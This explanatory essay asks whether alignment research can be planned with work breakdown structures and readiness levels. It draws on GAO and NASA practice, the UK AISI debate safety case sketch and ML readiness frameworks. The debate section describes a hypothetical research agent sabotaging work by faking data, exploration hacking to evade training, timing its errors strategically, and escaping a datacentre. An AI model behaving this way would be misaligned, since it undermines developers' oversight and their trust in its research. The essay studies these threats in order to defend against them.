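# Whether alignment research can be organised with readiness levels and work breakdown structures

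## Readiness levels, work breakdown structures and the alignment problem

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Engineers who build spacecraft, warships or large software systems have tools for organising work too big for any one team. They divide the project into parts with a work breakdown structure (WBS), chart the dependencies between the parts, and score how mature each new technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). People disagree about whether these tools suit alignment research. Some would divide the problem into parts, and some would rate the maturity of the methods. Others think that nobody yet knows what the parts are, or that plans should cover only the next step.

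Alignment research has to produce a way of building AI systems that behave as intended, and evidence good enough for somebody to rely on such a system. Several kinds of work contribute. Training methods shape a model's behaviour directly, for example by having people rank its answers and then adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. In evaluations, researchers put a model in situations where it could deceive or disobey, and record what it does. Theorists try to state the target exactly, for instance by defining mathematically what it would take for an AI system to let its operators switch it off.

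These are names of fields, and nobody can deliver a field such as interpretability on a given date. This becomes a problem as soon as a planner tries to draw up a work breakdown structure.

### Dividing and ordering the work

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has published guidance based on how the better-run ones work. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes a work breakdown structure (WBS) as a breakdown of a programme's end product into elements small enough to manage. The end product is at the top, with its main deliverables below it. Each branch is divided further until it reaches work packages, the lowest level, which a manager can schedule and assign. One sample WBS, for a software project, has seven main branches: management, requirements, design, construction, testing, going live and support. The testing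 branch splits into seven deliverables, from a system test plan to approved user documentation.

Splitting the work follows the "100 percent rule", which *The Government Managers Guide to the Work Breakdown Structure* defines as requiring the work in the parts to add up to 100 percent of the work in the item being split. If the parts add up to less, somebody has forgotten some of the work, and the gap will cause a delay later. If they add up to more, a team is doing work outside the project or two teams are doing the same work.

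Mosaic Projects' *WP1011 WBS*, a consultancy's paper, traces the work breakdown structure to PERT, an early technique for scheduling projects. The Department of Defense, NASA and the aerospace industry described the approach in a 1962 guide, and the department made it a military standard in 1968. NASA's *WBS Handbook* (2010), which the agency last revised in June 2025, presents it as a method for research as well as for construction and operations. Planners don't need to know every element at the start. GAO expects the structure to begin coarse and gain detail as they learn more about the programme, and it accepts early requirements and design concepts as a stand-in until a detailed structure exists.

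So a WBS may suit science as well as bridge-building, but the upper levels are difficult to define for alignment. If the top item is "an AI system safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence for it", the five fields will not work as the branches below it. They overlap, since an interpretability tool may also serve as an evaluation, and nobody has shown that success in all five would be enough. A planner would have to replace them with deliverables, such as a test that catches a model misreporting its own reasoning, and then argue that the list is complete. Safety case sketches, which lay out the argument for a system's safety and mark the gaps, are one attempt at such a list.

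A WBS does not specify the order or dates of the work. To add these, planners draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each work package to the packages that need its results. Once every package has a duration, planners can find the longest chain of dependent packages, called the critical path, which sets the shortest time in which the project can finish.

Suppose a project has three tasks. A takes 3 months, B takes 5, and C takes 4 and needs the results of both. If A and B start together, C can start after month 5, when B is done, and the project ends after month 9. The critical path is B followed by C, so a week's delay to either delays the whole project by a week. A could run two months late without delaying C, so adding staff to A would not make the project finish sooner.

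Now let B be a discovery, and write b for the number of months it takes. The length of the project is

max(3, b) + 4 months.

That is at least 7 months, with no upper limit. If b is 1, the critical path runs through A and the project takes 7 months, but if b is 24, the path runs through B and the project takes 28. A planner who does not know b cannot say when the project will end, or even which of the two tasks will determine the end date. A range for b would help. If similar discoveries had always taken between 2 and 10 months, the project would take between 7 and 14. But that range has to come from past discoveries, and a new field has few of them. If B might fail, C might never start, and the project's length would then be undefined.

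### The nine levels

Readiness levels address a different worry, that a part may exist on paper and be on schedule but still not work. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits the first scale, which had seven levels, to NASA researcher Stan Sadin in 1974. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988) presented the idea at a conference in October 1988, in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, and NASA formally defined the levels in 1989. According to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), they were motivated by researchers and mission planners having different views of what counted as proof that a technology was ready.

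The seven-level scale stopped at a system validated in space. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a NASA white paper, set out nine levels with a description and examples for each. The two extra levels are for a finished system that has qualified for flight and one that has been proven in flight.

The Department of Defense adopted the scale next. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) traces this to a 1999 report in which GAO concluded that immature technology was making weapons programmes riskier, and recommended TRLs as a remedy. The department endorsed TRLs in 2001, though Olechowski and colleagues make the stronger claim that it required them in all new procurement from that year. TRLs are still used, now alongside other scales. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes four others, which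 cover whether a contractor can manufacture the technology, whether buyers have committed, whether a funded requirement exists, and whether soldiers can and will use it.

The definitions below are lightly shortened from GAO's. The evidence column is the one for software, which is closer to an alignment method than hardware is. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of components for trying out an idea in the laboratory.

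| TRL | Definition | Typical evidence for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Research articles; perhaps an early laboratory model |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Analytic studies, small units of code, comparisons of competing techniques |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment | Algorithms running in a laboratory; results that confirm the critical properties |
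| 4 | Component or breadboard validated in a laboratory | A stand-alone prototype that solves a full-scale synthetic problem or processes fully representative data |
| 5 | Component or breadboard validated in a relevant environment | A system architecture with performance requirements; software under formal change control |
| 6 | System or subsystem prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Laboratory tests of a near-final package; an analysis of how the tests differ from real use |
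| 7 | System prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Critical properties measured against requirements in operating conditions |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified by test and demonstration | Published documentation; measured reserves of software resources |
| 9 | Actual system proven in successful mission operations | Production records that confirm operational success |

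Each level differs from the next mostly in how closely the test resembles real use. TRLs 5 and 6 require a relevant environment, meaning test conditions close enough to real use for a result to carry over. The Department of Defense wants those conditions to reproduce the most important and most stressing aspects of operation. In one of Mankins's examples, a new solar-cell material reaches TRL 5 when engineers build it into an array with power supplies and supporting structure, and test the array in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. In another, a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid has to go into orbit to reach TRL 6, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works, and no laboratory on the ground can supply all three. The engineers could choose the right test in each case because they already knew what might make the technology fail.

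Mankins describes TRL 1 as the point at which scientific research begins to turn into applied work, and under the white paper's scheme science programmes mostly cover the cost of the first two levels. The scale starts after a discovery, so Task B in the example above has no readiness level until somebody makes the discovery. Work on a mature technology can also start at TRL 1. NASA explains that a major improvement to a fuel cell already flying on the space shuttle would enter at that level, while the original design stayed at 9.

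### How an assessment works

A readiness assessment begins with a plan and a team. GAO recommends three to five experts, drawn from outside the programme if the result will inform a formal decision. The team scores only critical technologies, which are those that the system needs to meet its requirements and that are either new or used in a new way. A familiar component can become critical again when engineers move it into an environment it was never qualified for.

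DAU's *Technology Maturity and Technology Readiness Assessments* (2023), an extract from the defence acquisition guidebook, tells programme managers to use the WBS to identify critical technologies, and GAO calls this the most common approach. The team checks whether each element in the WBS is new and whether the system depends on it. The Department of Energy's clean-up office found that the WBS could miss some critical technologies. For nuclear waste plants, its assessors work from flow diagrams instead, which also show how the pieces of the plant connect. Both methods divide the system into parts before rating them, so any part left off the list goes unrated.

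The team then agrees with the programme manager on what evidence each level requires, reads the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests and assigns a level to each technology. If a large programme groups its technologies, each group gets the score of its least mature technology. For TRL 5 or 6, the Department of Defense asks for a body of data, or an accepted theory, that supports confidence across the full range of intended uses, so one or two demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough. The team can decline to assign a level if the tests were too unlike real use, although GAO describes such cases as unusual. The report sets out the evidence for each score and includes any dissent. Experts estimate that a rating stays current for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes.

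The scores matter most at gates, the decision points that a project passes only with specified evidence. Olechowski and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense expects acquisition programmes to reach TRL 4 at milestone A, TRL 6 at milestone B and TRL 7 at milestone C. Milestone B matters most because the programme then commits to developing the full system. Under US law, a major programme cannot pass it until the responsible official certifies that the technology has worked in a relevant environment or waives the rule on national security grounds. GAO would require one level higher, TRL 7. When a technology falls short, the manager can switch to a mature alternative, persuade the users to accept a lesser requirement, or keep working on it and wait.

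### Three separate questions

Applying readiness levels and work breakdown structures to alignment raises the questions of whether the problem can be divided, whether anyone can rate progress on each part, and whether anyone can schedule the parts. For most of a warship the answer to all three is yes, so shipbuilders have little reason to distinguish them. In research, a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others.

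In mathematics, a problem can be broken down into well-defined work that no one can schedule. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. That left one exactly stated task, which was to prove the conjecture. Everyone agreed that it was still unproved, but no one could predict when that would change. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the proof of the theorem in 1994.

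Researchers can rate a method's readiness without first dividing the problem into parts. A drug company can take a compound through each phase of clinical trials while pharmacologists still argue about how it works. Similarly, researchers could rate an AI training method on its test results without agreeing on the parts of the alignment problem. Even when they can identify a part of the problem, they may struggle to rate methods for it. Supervising systems more capable than their overseers looks like a distinct part, but a TRL of 5 or 6 would require test conditions that resemble those systems, and it is hard to say what those conditions should be when the systems do not exist yet.

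GAO also warns that a readiness assessment does not show what it will take to finish developing a technology, and that moving from TRL 3 to 4 may take a very different amount of work from moving from 6 to 7. Managers who want to know what the next level will take need another tool, such as Advancement Degree of Difficulty.

Scheduling is harder than it looks. A laboratory can always put six months of interpretability research on a calendar, with staff and a budget, but that only schedules the effort. In the three-task example, C needs whatever B was supposed to find, so C cannot begin if B has spent five months looking without finding it.

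## The case for dividing alignment into subproblems

In the three-task example, C had to wait for whatever B discovered. People who want to divide alignment into subproblems think researchers can often avoid this wait. If researchers can state exactly what B has to deliver, a second group can take that result as given and start on C straight away. A subproblem here means a part of the alignment problem stated precisely enough that people can work on it, and judge whether it is solved, separately from the rest.

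The fullest plan of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. Its alignment team published an agenda in May 2025 that starts from the view that no known technical method will stay reliable once AI systems pass human level. The team proposes to take a promising approach to alignment and write a safety case sketch for it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch would show where that argument has gaps. The team would then restate the gaps as problems in established fields such as complexity theory and game theory, find specialists there who do not yet work on alignment, and fund them to work in parallel.

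### The reason for coordinating

A usable alignment method needs a theoretical argument that it works, experiments that check the theory on real models, and engineering that makes it cheap enough to use. These depend on each other. For example, a theorist might prove something about a training method that nobody can afford to run. UK AISI thinks such links are hard to spot, so researchers struggle to tell which problem most needs solving next. They then choose problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable, and neglect others that the whole effort needs.

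Jacob Pfau, a member of the team, explained the method in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025). Developers mostly rely on test datasets, which cannot cover every case in advance. A mathematical proof that a particular model will never produce an unsafe output would be conclusive, but seems too hard to get. The team wants something in between. Theorists would prove that a training process leads to honest behaviour if it runs to completion, and experimenters would gather evidence that a real training run reached completion. The team calls the theorists' part an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that the system will meet some specification given enough good human data, training time and network capacity.

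The team chose honesty as the property to guarantee. A dishonest system could hide the information people need to judge its safety, and an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. The team also considers honesty easier to define, and sometimes to check, than other desirable properties of an AI system.

### The debate sketch, claim by claim

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the worked example of a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people are. Developers send a question into a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They worry that the agent will sabotage the research,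 for instance by faking data in a way no human reader would notice.

To prevent this, they train the agent through debate, in which two copies of the model argue and the reward depends on the judge's verdict. Buhl and colleagues have in mind prover-estimator debate, where one copy breaks the answer into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. Human judges would be too slow to settle every debate, so another model imitates their judgement.

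The argument for safety has four main claims. The first is that the agent has learned to play this game well. More exactly, training has brought the two copies close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither could score better by switching to any other strategy. Three things have to hold:

- Such an equilibrium exists for players with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues want a proof of this.
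- Training has settled down. Developers can see this from diminishing returns to further training.
- The place where it settled is close to the global equilibrium, and is not just a spot where small changes no longer help.

The third of these is the hardest. The sketch's only evidence that ordinary training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time is a result about much simpler games. Even if training could find it, the model might prevent this by exploration hacking, which means avoiding high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that this is the main danger, and they leave the box for evidence blank. They also don't know how to rule exploration hacking out, but one idea they list is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration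 hacking.

The second claim is that a system playing near the equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction, ε′, of cases. Nobody can check this directly, because debate is meant to supervise answers that people cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of debate before a judge. Running M would be wholly impractical. A debate follows only one line, much as a game of Go follows one path through all the possible moves but still gives some evidence of who plays better.

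This replaces one hard question with two. The first is whether debate gives roughly the same answers as M. It would not if a debater could win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side can find in a practical amount of time. The second is whether M's answers are true. They could be wrong if the judges make systematic errors, if the model imitating the judges does so badly or deceitfully, or if some false conclusions can survive any amount of step-by-step argument. M must also be stable, meaning that small changes in its input probabilities do not flip the result. The evidence box for stability is blank too. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the most difficult parts of the whole case.

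The third claim is that the error rate stays below a slightly higher level, ε, once the agent is in use. The developers keep debating the agent's answers and actions and retrain it at regular intervals with the same reward, so it stays under the same pressure to be truthful. The remaining work is mostly to set up the retraining correctly, for example by doing it often enough and updating every copy of the model.

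The fourth claim is that being right most of the time is enough. Suppose that sabotaging a paper takes at least Z bad actions and the agent takes n actions in a run. The expected number of errors is

n × ε.

If n is 1,000, ε is 0.001 and Z is 20, developers should expect one error per run. If errors fell at random, the chance of 20 in one run would be less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that could choose when to err might make 20 errors in one run out of every 20 and none in the others, and its average would still be one. So the average alone cannot show that the setting is safe. UK AISI similarly says in its agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, while the worst case is a model that controls them strategically. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and they rely on resets to stop the agent from building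 up errors across runs.

### What depends on what

The table sets out the subproblems under each claim and what each claim takes from the others.

| Claim | Main subproblems | What it needs from the other claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent learned the game well | Prove that an efficient equilibrium exists; show that real training can find it; rule out exploration hacking | A debate protocol and a trustworthy reward (claim 2) |
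| 2. The game rewards correct answers | Defeat obfuscated arguments; establish stability; limit human error; imitate human judges faithfully | Possibly the defences against scheming developed for claim 1, to protect the judge model |
| 3. Behaviour stays similar in use | Retrain often enough; keep all copies up to date | A well-trained agent (claim 1), a sound reward (claim 2) and a setting that tolerates a few errors (claim 4) |
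| 4. Being right most of the time is enough | Estimate how many bad actions sabotage takes; isolate each run from the others | The error rate (claim 3) |

In a dependency graph, claims 1 and 2 support claim 3, claim 3 supports claim 4, and claim 4 supports the conclusion that the agent is safe to use. Claim 3 also depends on part of claim 4, because it relies on retraining, which only works where a few errors do little damage. Claims 1 and 2 also depend on each other. Better exploration may not help if the reward is bad, and the reward depends on a judge model that may need the same protection against scheming as the agent.

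A planner cannot find a critical path through a graph with loops, because each task in a loop must wait for another task in the same loop. Breaking the claims into smaller pieces may remove the loops. The number of bad actions that sabotage would take does not depend on the agent's error rate, so one team could estimate it first. Developers might also remove the loop between claims 1 and 2 if they could secure the judge model first and then use it to train the agent.

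The arrows also differ from those in an ordinary project schedule because they show what the finished argument depends on, which may not be what a researcher needs to start. Claim 2 describes what happens if the agent is near the equilibrium, so a theorist can try to prove it without a trained agent. Division might therefore work even though the finished safety case is so interconnected. The risk is that the proof would be of little use if no real model learns to play the game well.

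The sketch branches like a WBS, but the items in a safety case are claims rather than deliverables. Extra time can help a team finish a late deliverable, but it won't help if a claim is false.

A safety case also has a counterpart to the 100 percent rule. Whenever the writers split a claim into parts that do not logically imply it, they must add a "side-claim" explaining why the parts are enough. Buhl and colleagues do this in several places. They propose to use red-teaming, in which people look for problems, to show that they have found all the ways M could go wrong, and they would rely on expert advice for the list of ways the agent could cause harm. This is a much weaker check than the 100 percent rule, because a project manager can compare the work packages with an agreed scope, but nobody has an agreed list of the ways a slightly superhuman agent might cause harm.

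The sketch covers only part of its own example. The developers would also use a second copy of the system as an adviser, which would need a separate argument, as would the two copies in combination. Buhl and colleagues identify three dangers but work through only research sabotage, leaving out malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre. The case also excludes situations in which a few errors could be disastrous. Claims 3 and 4 both fail in those situations, which Buhl and colleagues think probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems.

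They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they value the sketch mainly because writing it showed them what to work on. That is a reasonable standard for a research plan. GAO lets a programme begin with a coarse WBS and fill it in later, and a specialist can at least see from a blank evidence box what is missing.

The opposite criticism is that this kind of work has drifted too far from the engineering practice it borrows from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers rarely treat a safety case as safety-critical industries do, as a tool for reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism, since it was written long before the system would exist and includes retraining during use. But it starts with a method, debate, and asks what would make it sufficient. Starting with a list of hazards might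 have led to different subproblems.

### Eliciting bad contexts

The team's favourite example of a useful division is a subproblem called eliciting bad contexts. Suppose a model behaves well on every question its developers have tried, but would behave badly on some similar input. The task is to find that input. Pfau suspects that an efficient search would have to use the model's internals as well as its answers.

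UK AISI thinks that stating the problem this way helps two groups of researchers and means neither has to wait for the other. Interpretability researchers only have to find the inputs that change the model's behaviour, and can leave most of the network unexplained. Debate researchers can assume that somebody will supply a method for finding those inputs, and design their training game around it.

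A good search method would be useful in several parts of the safety case. It could expose exploration hacking, which would support the first claim. Buhl and colleagues also hope it could produce training data that resembles real use, which might help extend the case to high-stakes settings. A failure would therefore weaken several parts of the argument at once, so the team's plan to fund several approaches is a sensible precaution.

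The team describes most of the remaining questions on its list as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that they don't depend on progress elsewhere and that a specialist can understand them without studying the whole debate sketch. It estimates that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there were in 2025.

Some of the problems fit this description well. The proof for prover-estimator debate requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately, and the team asks whether a theorist could weaken that requirement. A complexity theorist could work on this alone, and others could check the proof. Another problem is to define honesty formally, so that the definition can replace the demand for correct answers. A proof cannot settle whether a proposed definition captures what people meant by honesty, so somebody would have to judge that. The team admits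 that many of its listed problems "are not concrete enough to work on yet". On the website of the team's fund, UK AISI quotes Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who advises the fund, as saying that the general goals of alignment may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take a great deal of research.

A reader who commented on the agenda doubted that debate would succeed but liked the subproblems, because many would be useful whichever training method succeeded. Pfau had similarly predicted in the talk that replacing debate with another oversight method would leave much the same subproblems. If so, dividing the problem is probably worthwhile even for people who would have chosen a different approach. This argument applies more to exploration hacking than to the details of prover-estimator debate.

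The same reader worried that some items on the list were the whole alignment problem restated. Systematic human error was one example. If you model people in enough detail, almost any mistake looks systematic, so a researcher who tries to define it formally before doing anything else may never finish. The team replied with a narrower version, in which people are assumed to be wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and the debate is designed to report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer. The team acknowledged that this still requires a large assumption about people, but a theorist can work with it. As this exchange illustrates, the method requires someone who keeps narrowing a vague worry until a specialist can use it.

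### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for such work, with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. That was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

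UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. By this time new backers had joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and total funding had reached £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

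Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and grantees can also get computing time and advice from the alignment team. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a process somewhat like ordinary project management. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", and the fund normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. Some partners run their own part of the programme. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million to four projects in Canada.

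The institute picked three projects to show the range of what it has paid for:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI". One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the builders train the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and forgets.
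- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on larger models, developers could better predict which solution a training run will reach.

Of the three projects, Stanford's comes closest to addressing a gap in the debate sketch, because the sketch's first claim depends on knowing where training ends up. The other two take their own approaches. The fund has drawn in specialists from other fields, which was one of the agenda's aims.

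It is less clear that the fund coordinates them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by academic discipline so that an economist or cognitive scientist can quickly find the relevant ones, and the institute also welcomes proposals on unlisted problems. When The Alignment Project launched its research agenda, the organisers admitted that some areas were much more detailed than others and that many of the alignment questions were about debate and scalable oversight, because the teams had worked on those areas.

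This is a sensible way to run an open call, but it differs from assigning people to the gaps in a safety case. Applicants still choose what to propose, and they will probably choose problems that appeal to them and look feasible, which is the habit the agenda was meant to correct. The institute can counter this when it selects projects, but only if someone applies to work on the neglected gaps.

The institute said in February 2026 that it would open another round that summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the team's researchers helped to found Resolution, a non-profit pursuing a range of theoretical and empirical approaches. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes funding several times the size of the Alignment Project's, of which $52 million depends on hiring and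 computing needs. Resolution will pass a small part of the money to outside researchers.

Resolution's founders also give a newer reason to state problems precisely. They plan to automate much of their research, and they think theory makes this easier because it gives them a better way to filter what the automated researchers produce. They consider a proof worth a thousand experiments. If they are right, researchers can now give a well-stated subproblem to an AI system as well as to a mathematician.

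### Other ways to divide the problem

The institute divides an argument, whereas an earlier proposal divides the AI system itself, which is closer to what an engineer would do with a WBS. Hoang's *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) splits alignment into five steps: collect reliable data, infer the state of the world from it, work out how desirable people would find that state, turn the result into rewards, and train a system to act on those rewards. Hoang hoped that these steps were "sufficiently independent to be tackled separately".

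Hoang wanted to cover the whole design because a system is only as robust as its weakest part, and researchers who fix only the problems they have already identified will miss others. The 100 percent rule rests on much the same reasoning. The roadmap's details show how hard the parts are to separate. The system at the end of the chain acts on the world that supplies the data at the start, so it could increase its reward by feeding in false data that makes everything look ideal. To prevent this, whoever designs the rewards must also give the system a reason to keep the earlier steps accurate, and they cannot finish doing so without knowing how those steps might fail.

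Current AI systems also aren't divided along these lines. A large language model learns about the world and about what people want within a single network, so no team can remove the "world model" and perfect it separately. Hoang had noted that merging steps might be more efficient, and did not claim to have found the right division. Hoang wrote that the roadmap would be "full of gaps and false good ideas", and advised researchers to explore many alternatives because the field had no solid ground to build on yet.

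Another proposal divides alignment to suit the people who would do the work. Its premise is that alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is, which makes it hard to spend money on it or organise large groups. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shared standards and regularly make progress on very hard problems, so it might be worth accepting harder subproblems if established fields know how to work on them. The proposed subproblems are to build an AI system that reliably optimises any mathematical function it is given and to express human values as such a function. The first might suit computer scientists, but the second still contains most of the difficulty of saying what people want, and no established field has a standard method for it. The proposer also accepts that the choice of this split over another rests on intuition.

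Some people want to go further and have one central plan for all of AI safety. A newcomer to the field argued for this in 2025, after asking about 30 people what the overall plan was and finding no agreement. The newcomer suggested testing any project by imagining that it succeeded completely and asking whether AI would then be safe. The answer was usually no, because even a perfect alignment method, for example, would achieve little if the companies building AI systems did not adopt it. The newcomer wanted a short public plan that anyone could expand and that the community would replace whenever somebody produced a better one. Even a bad plan would help, the newcomer argued, because people could see from its flaws where to work.

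The published replies were friendly but did not settle on a plan. One reader recommended a technical paper from Google DeepMind for alignment and another document for governance. A second reader, who had helped to build a map of AI safety organisations, had also noticed a lack of coordination. On a website where people rate AI safety plans, this reader found only one with a score above zero, which suggested that the community was better at criticising plans than at replacing them. They proposed starting smaller, by collecting each organisation's account of how its work is supposed to help and checking whether these accounts fitted together.

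The call's author had anticipated the main objections. A central plan could be wrong and mislead the whole field, or it could draw money away from the odd idea that would have worked. The author replied that if the community thought it best to try many approaches for two years, that should be the plan. This deals with the objections, but it leaves researchers without a defined part of the problem to work on. The debate sketch defines such parts, but only for people willing to work on the assumption that debate, or something like it, will succeed.

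## The case for rating alignment methods by maturity

A company about to release an AI model has to decide which safety methods to rely on, whether or not anyone has divided the alignment problem into parts. Readiness levels could help with that decision. Researchers betting on debate and those who expect it to fail could still agree on how thoroughly it has been tested.

When researchers say a method works, they may mean it beat the alternatives on a benchmark, but a manager may take them to mean the company can rely on it. NASA's researchers and mission planners once disagreed in a similar way, and chemical regulators now face a similar problem. *Advancing the implementation of artificial intelligence in regulatory frameworks* describes ReadyAI, a project to define readiness levels for AI models in chemical risk assessment. Regulators would use the levels to judge how far to trust a model,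 and developers would know in advance what criteria it had to meet.

A scale would also show how far a published result is from a usable method. *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), lists feasibility among the requirements for an alignment solution and says that most of the solutions it covers "have very low Technology Readiness Levels". This is a general impression, since the chapter does not score the methods individually, and the research it cites runs only to 2024. Counting papers can make a field look more mature than it is. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2022) cites a review that started from more than 2,000 studies applying machine learning to COVID-19 and found no model fit for clinical use.

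Companies could also require safety methods to reach a minimum score before a model is released or used in a riskier way. AI companies compete to release models, so a team that decides in launch week whether its safety methods are good enough will be under pressure to say yes. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to give in to that pressure. For example, a company could promise not to let a model work unsupervised on its own research code until every safety method it relied on there had reached TRL 7. Outsiders could then ask to see the evidence for each score.

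Such a rule would need careful design, because a system normally scores no higher than its least mature part. A company that added an experimental monitor as a backup could therefore lower its score while making the product safer. One solution is to follow GAO and rate only critical technologies, which here would be the methods the company's safety case depends on.

### A scale for machine learning

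Lavin and colleagues, who work at companies, universities and NASA, think NASA's full process would be overkill for most software. They also think machine learning teams are too hasty. A typical team takes an existing model, adjusts it with its own data and deploys it, skipping most of the work that would show whether the model suits its new setting. They propose an alternative with ten levels.

| Level | Main work | Review before moving on |
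|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Ideas and mathematics, often without data | The head of the research team checks that the ideas are sound |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties, with sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers check the scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated conditions; a formal list of requirements | The results support the earlier claims, and others can reproduce them |
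| 3. System development | Rewriting research code as a sturdier prototype | Engineers join the panel |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration in a real scenario with real data | The panel considers usefulness, privacy and security |
| 5. Capability | Handover from researchers to a product team | The earlier technical checks are complete; everyone agrees on the product's requirements |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code for specific uses | The panel checks code quality and legal compliance |
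| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | The panel examines the data pipelines and tests |
| 8. Mission-ready | Tests of the final version, for instance by running it alongside the live system | Representatives of everyone involved go through every requirement |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | The owners repeat the review at regular intervals |

At each review, the panel either passes the technology or lists what the team still has to do. Every technology has one "TRL Card", which the team updates as it moves up. The card names the owners and reviewers and records the versions of the code, model and data. It also includes things that developers tend to know but not write down, such as the biases in a dataset. For each requirement, the team calculates

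risk = p(failure) × value,

where the value is a whole number from 1 to 10. A requirement with a value of 9 and a 20 percent chance of failure scores 1.8, while one with a value of 5 and a 10 percent chance scores 0.5. The team would probably test the 1.8 first.

The framework differs most from NASA's in its "switchbacks", which send a component down to an earlier level, where it has to pass the reviews again. Lavin and colleagues describe three kinds:

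- A discovery switchback follows an unexpected technical problem. Engineers at level 6 might learn that an image-recognition algorithm works only with a type of camera that the product may not have, and return it to level 3.
- A review switchback follows a panel's decision, often for business reasons such as a change in funding.
- An embedded switchback is part of the process from the start. For example, any change to a component of a deployed system sends the work back to level 7 or earlier.

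CAMS, a NASA project that looks for meteors with hundreds of security cameras, shows how maturity ratings can help. Shortly before deployment, its team tried a technique for learning from years of unlabelled footage. The technique improved test scores slightly but needed more work, so the team sent it back to level 7 and went ahead with the rest of the system.

Embedded switchbacks, which are planned returns to an earlier readiness level, would suit alignment methods well because AI companies replace their models so often. A method that had reached level 9 on one model would have to be shown to meet that level again on the next.

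Lavin and colleagues support their framework with accounts of five projects, from waste recycling to particle physics. The accounts show that people can use the framework in quite different fields, but they are weaker evidence that it improves results. They come from the framework's developers, and claims about what a team would have missed without it are matters of judgement. Lavin and colleagues compare the framework to a pilot's checklist and warn that it is not an autopilot.

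### The defence scale

A military image-recognition system can reach TRL 7 by working in a field trial, then fail in fog or against unfamiliar camouflage. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, also object that TRLs do not cover the quality of a system's data or whether its operators understand it. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. With a third author, they had already proposed an alternative. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, introduced the AI Readiness Level (AIRL), which has five criteria:

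- Alignment: the system's objectives, behaviour and outputs agree with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders have set.
- Justified confidence: test results give good reason to expect reliable performance, including in difficult conditions.
- Governance: particular people are accountable for the system, monitor it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of use. A drone trained only on summer images would score low for winter operations.
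- Human readiness: operators and commanders have the training and procedures to use the system properly.

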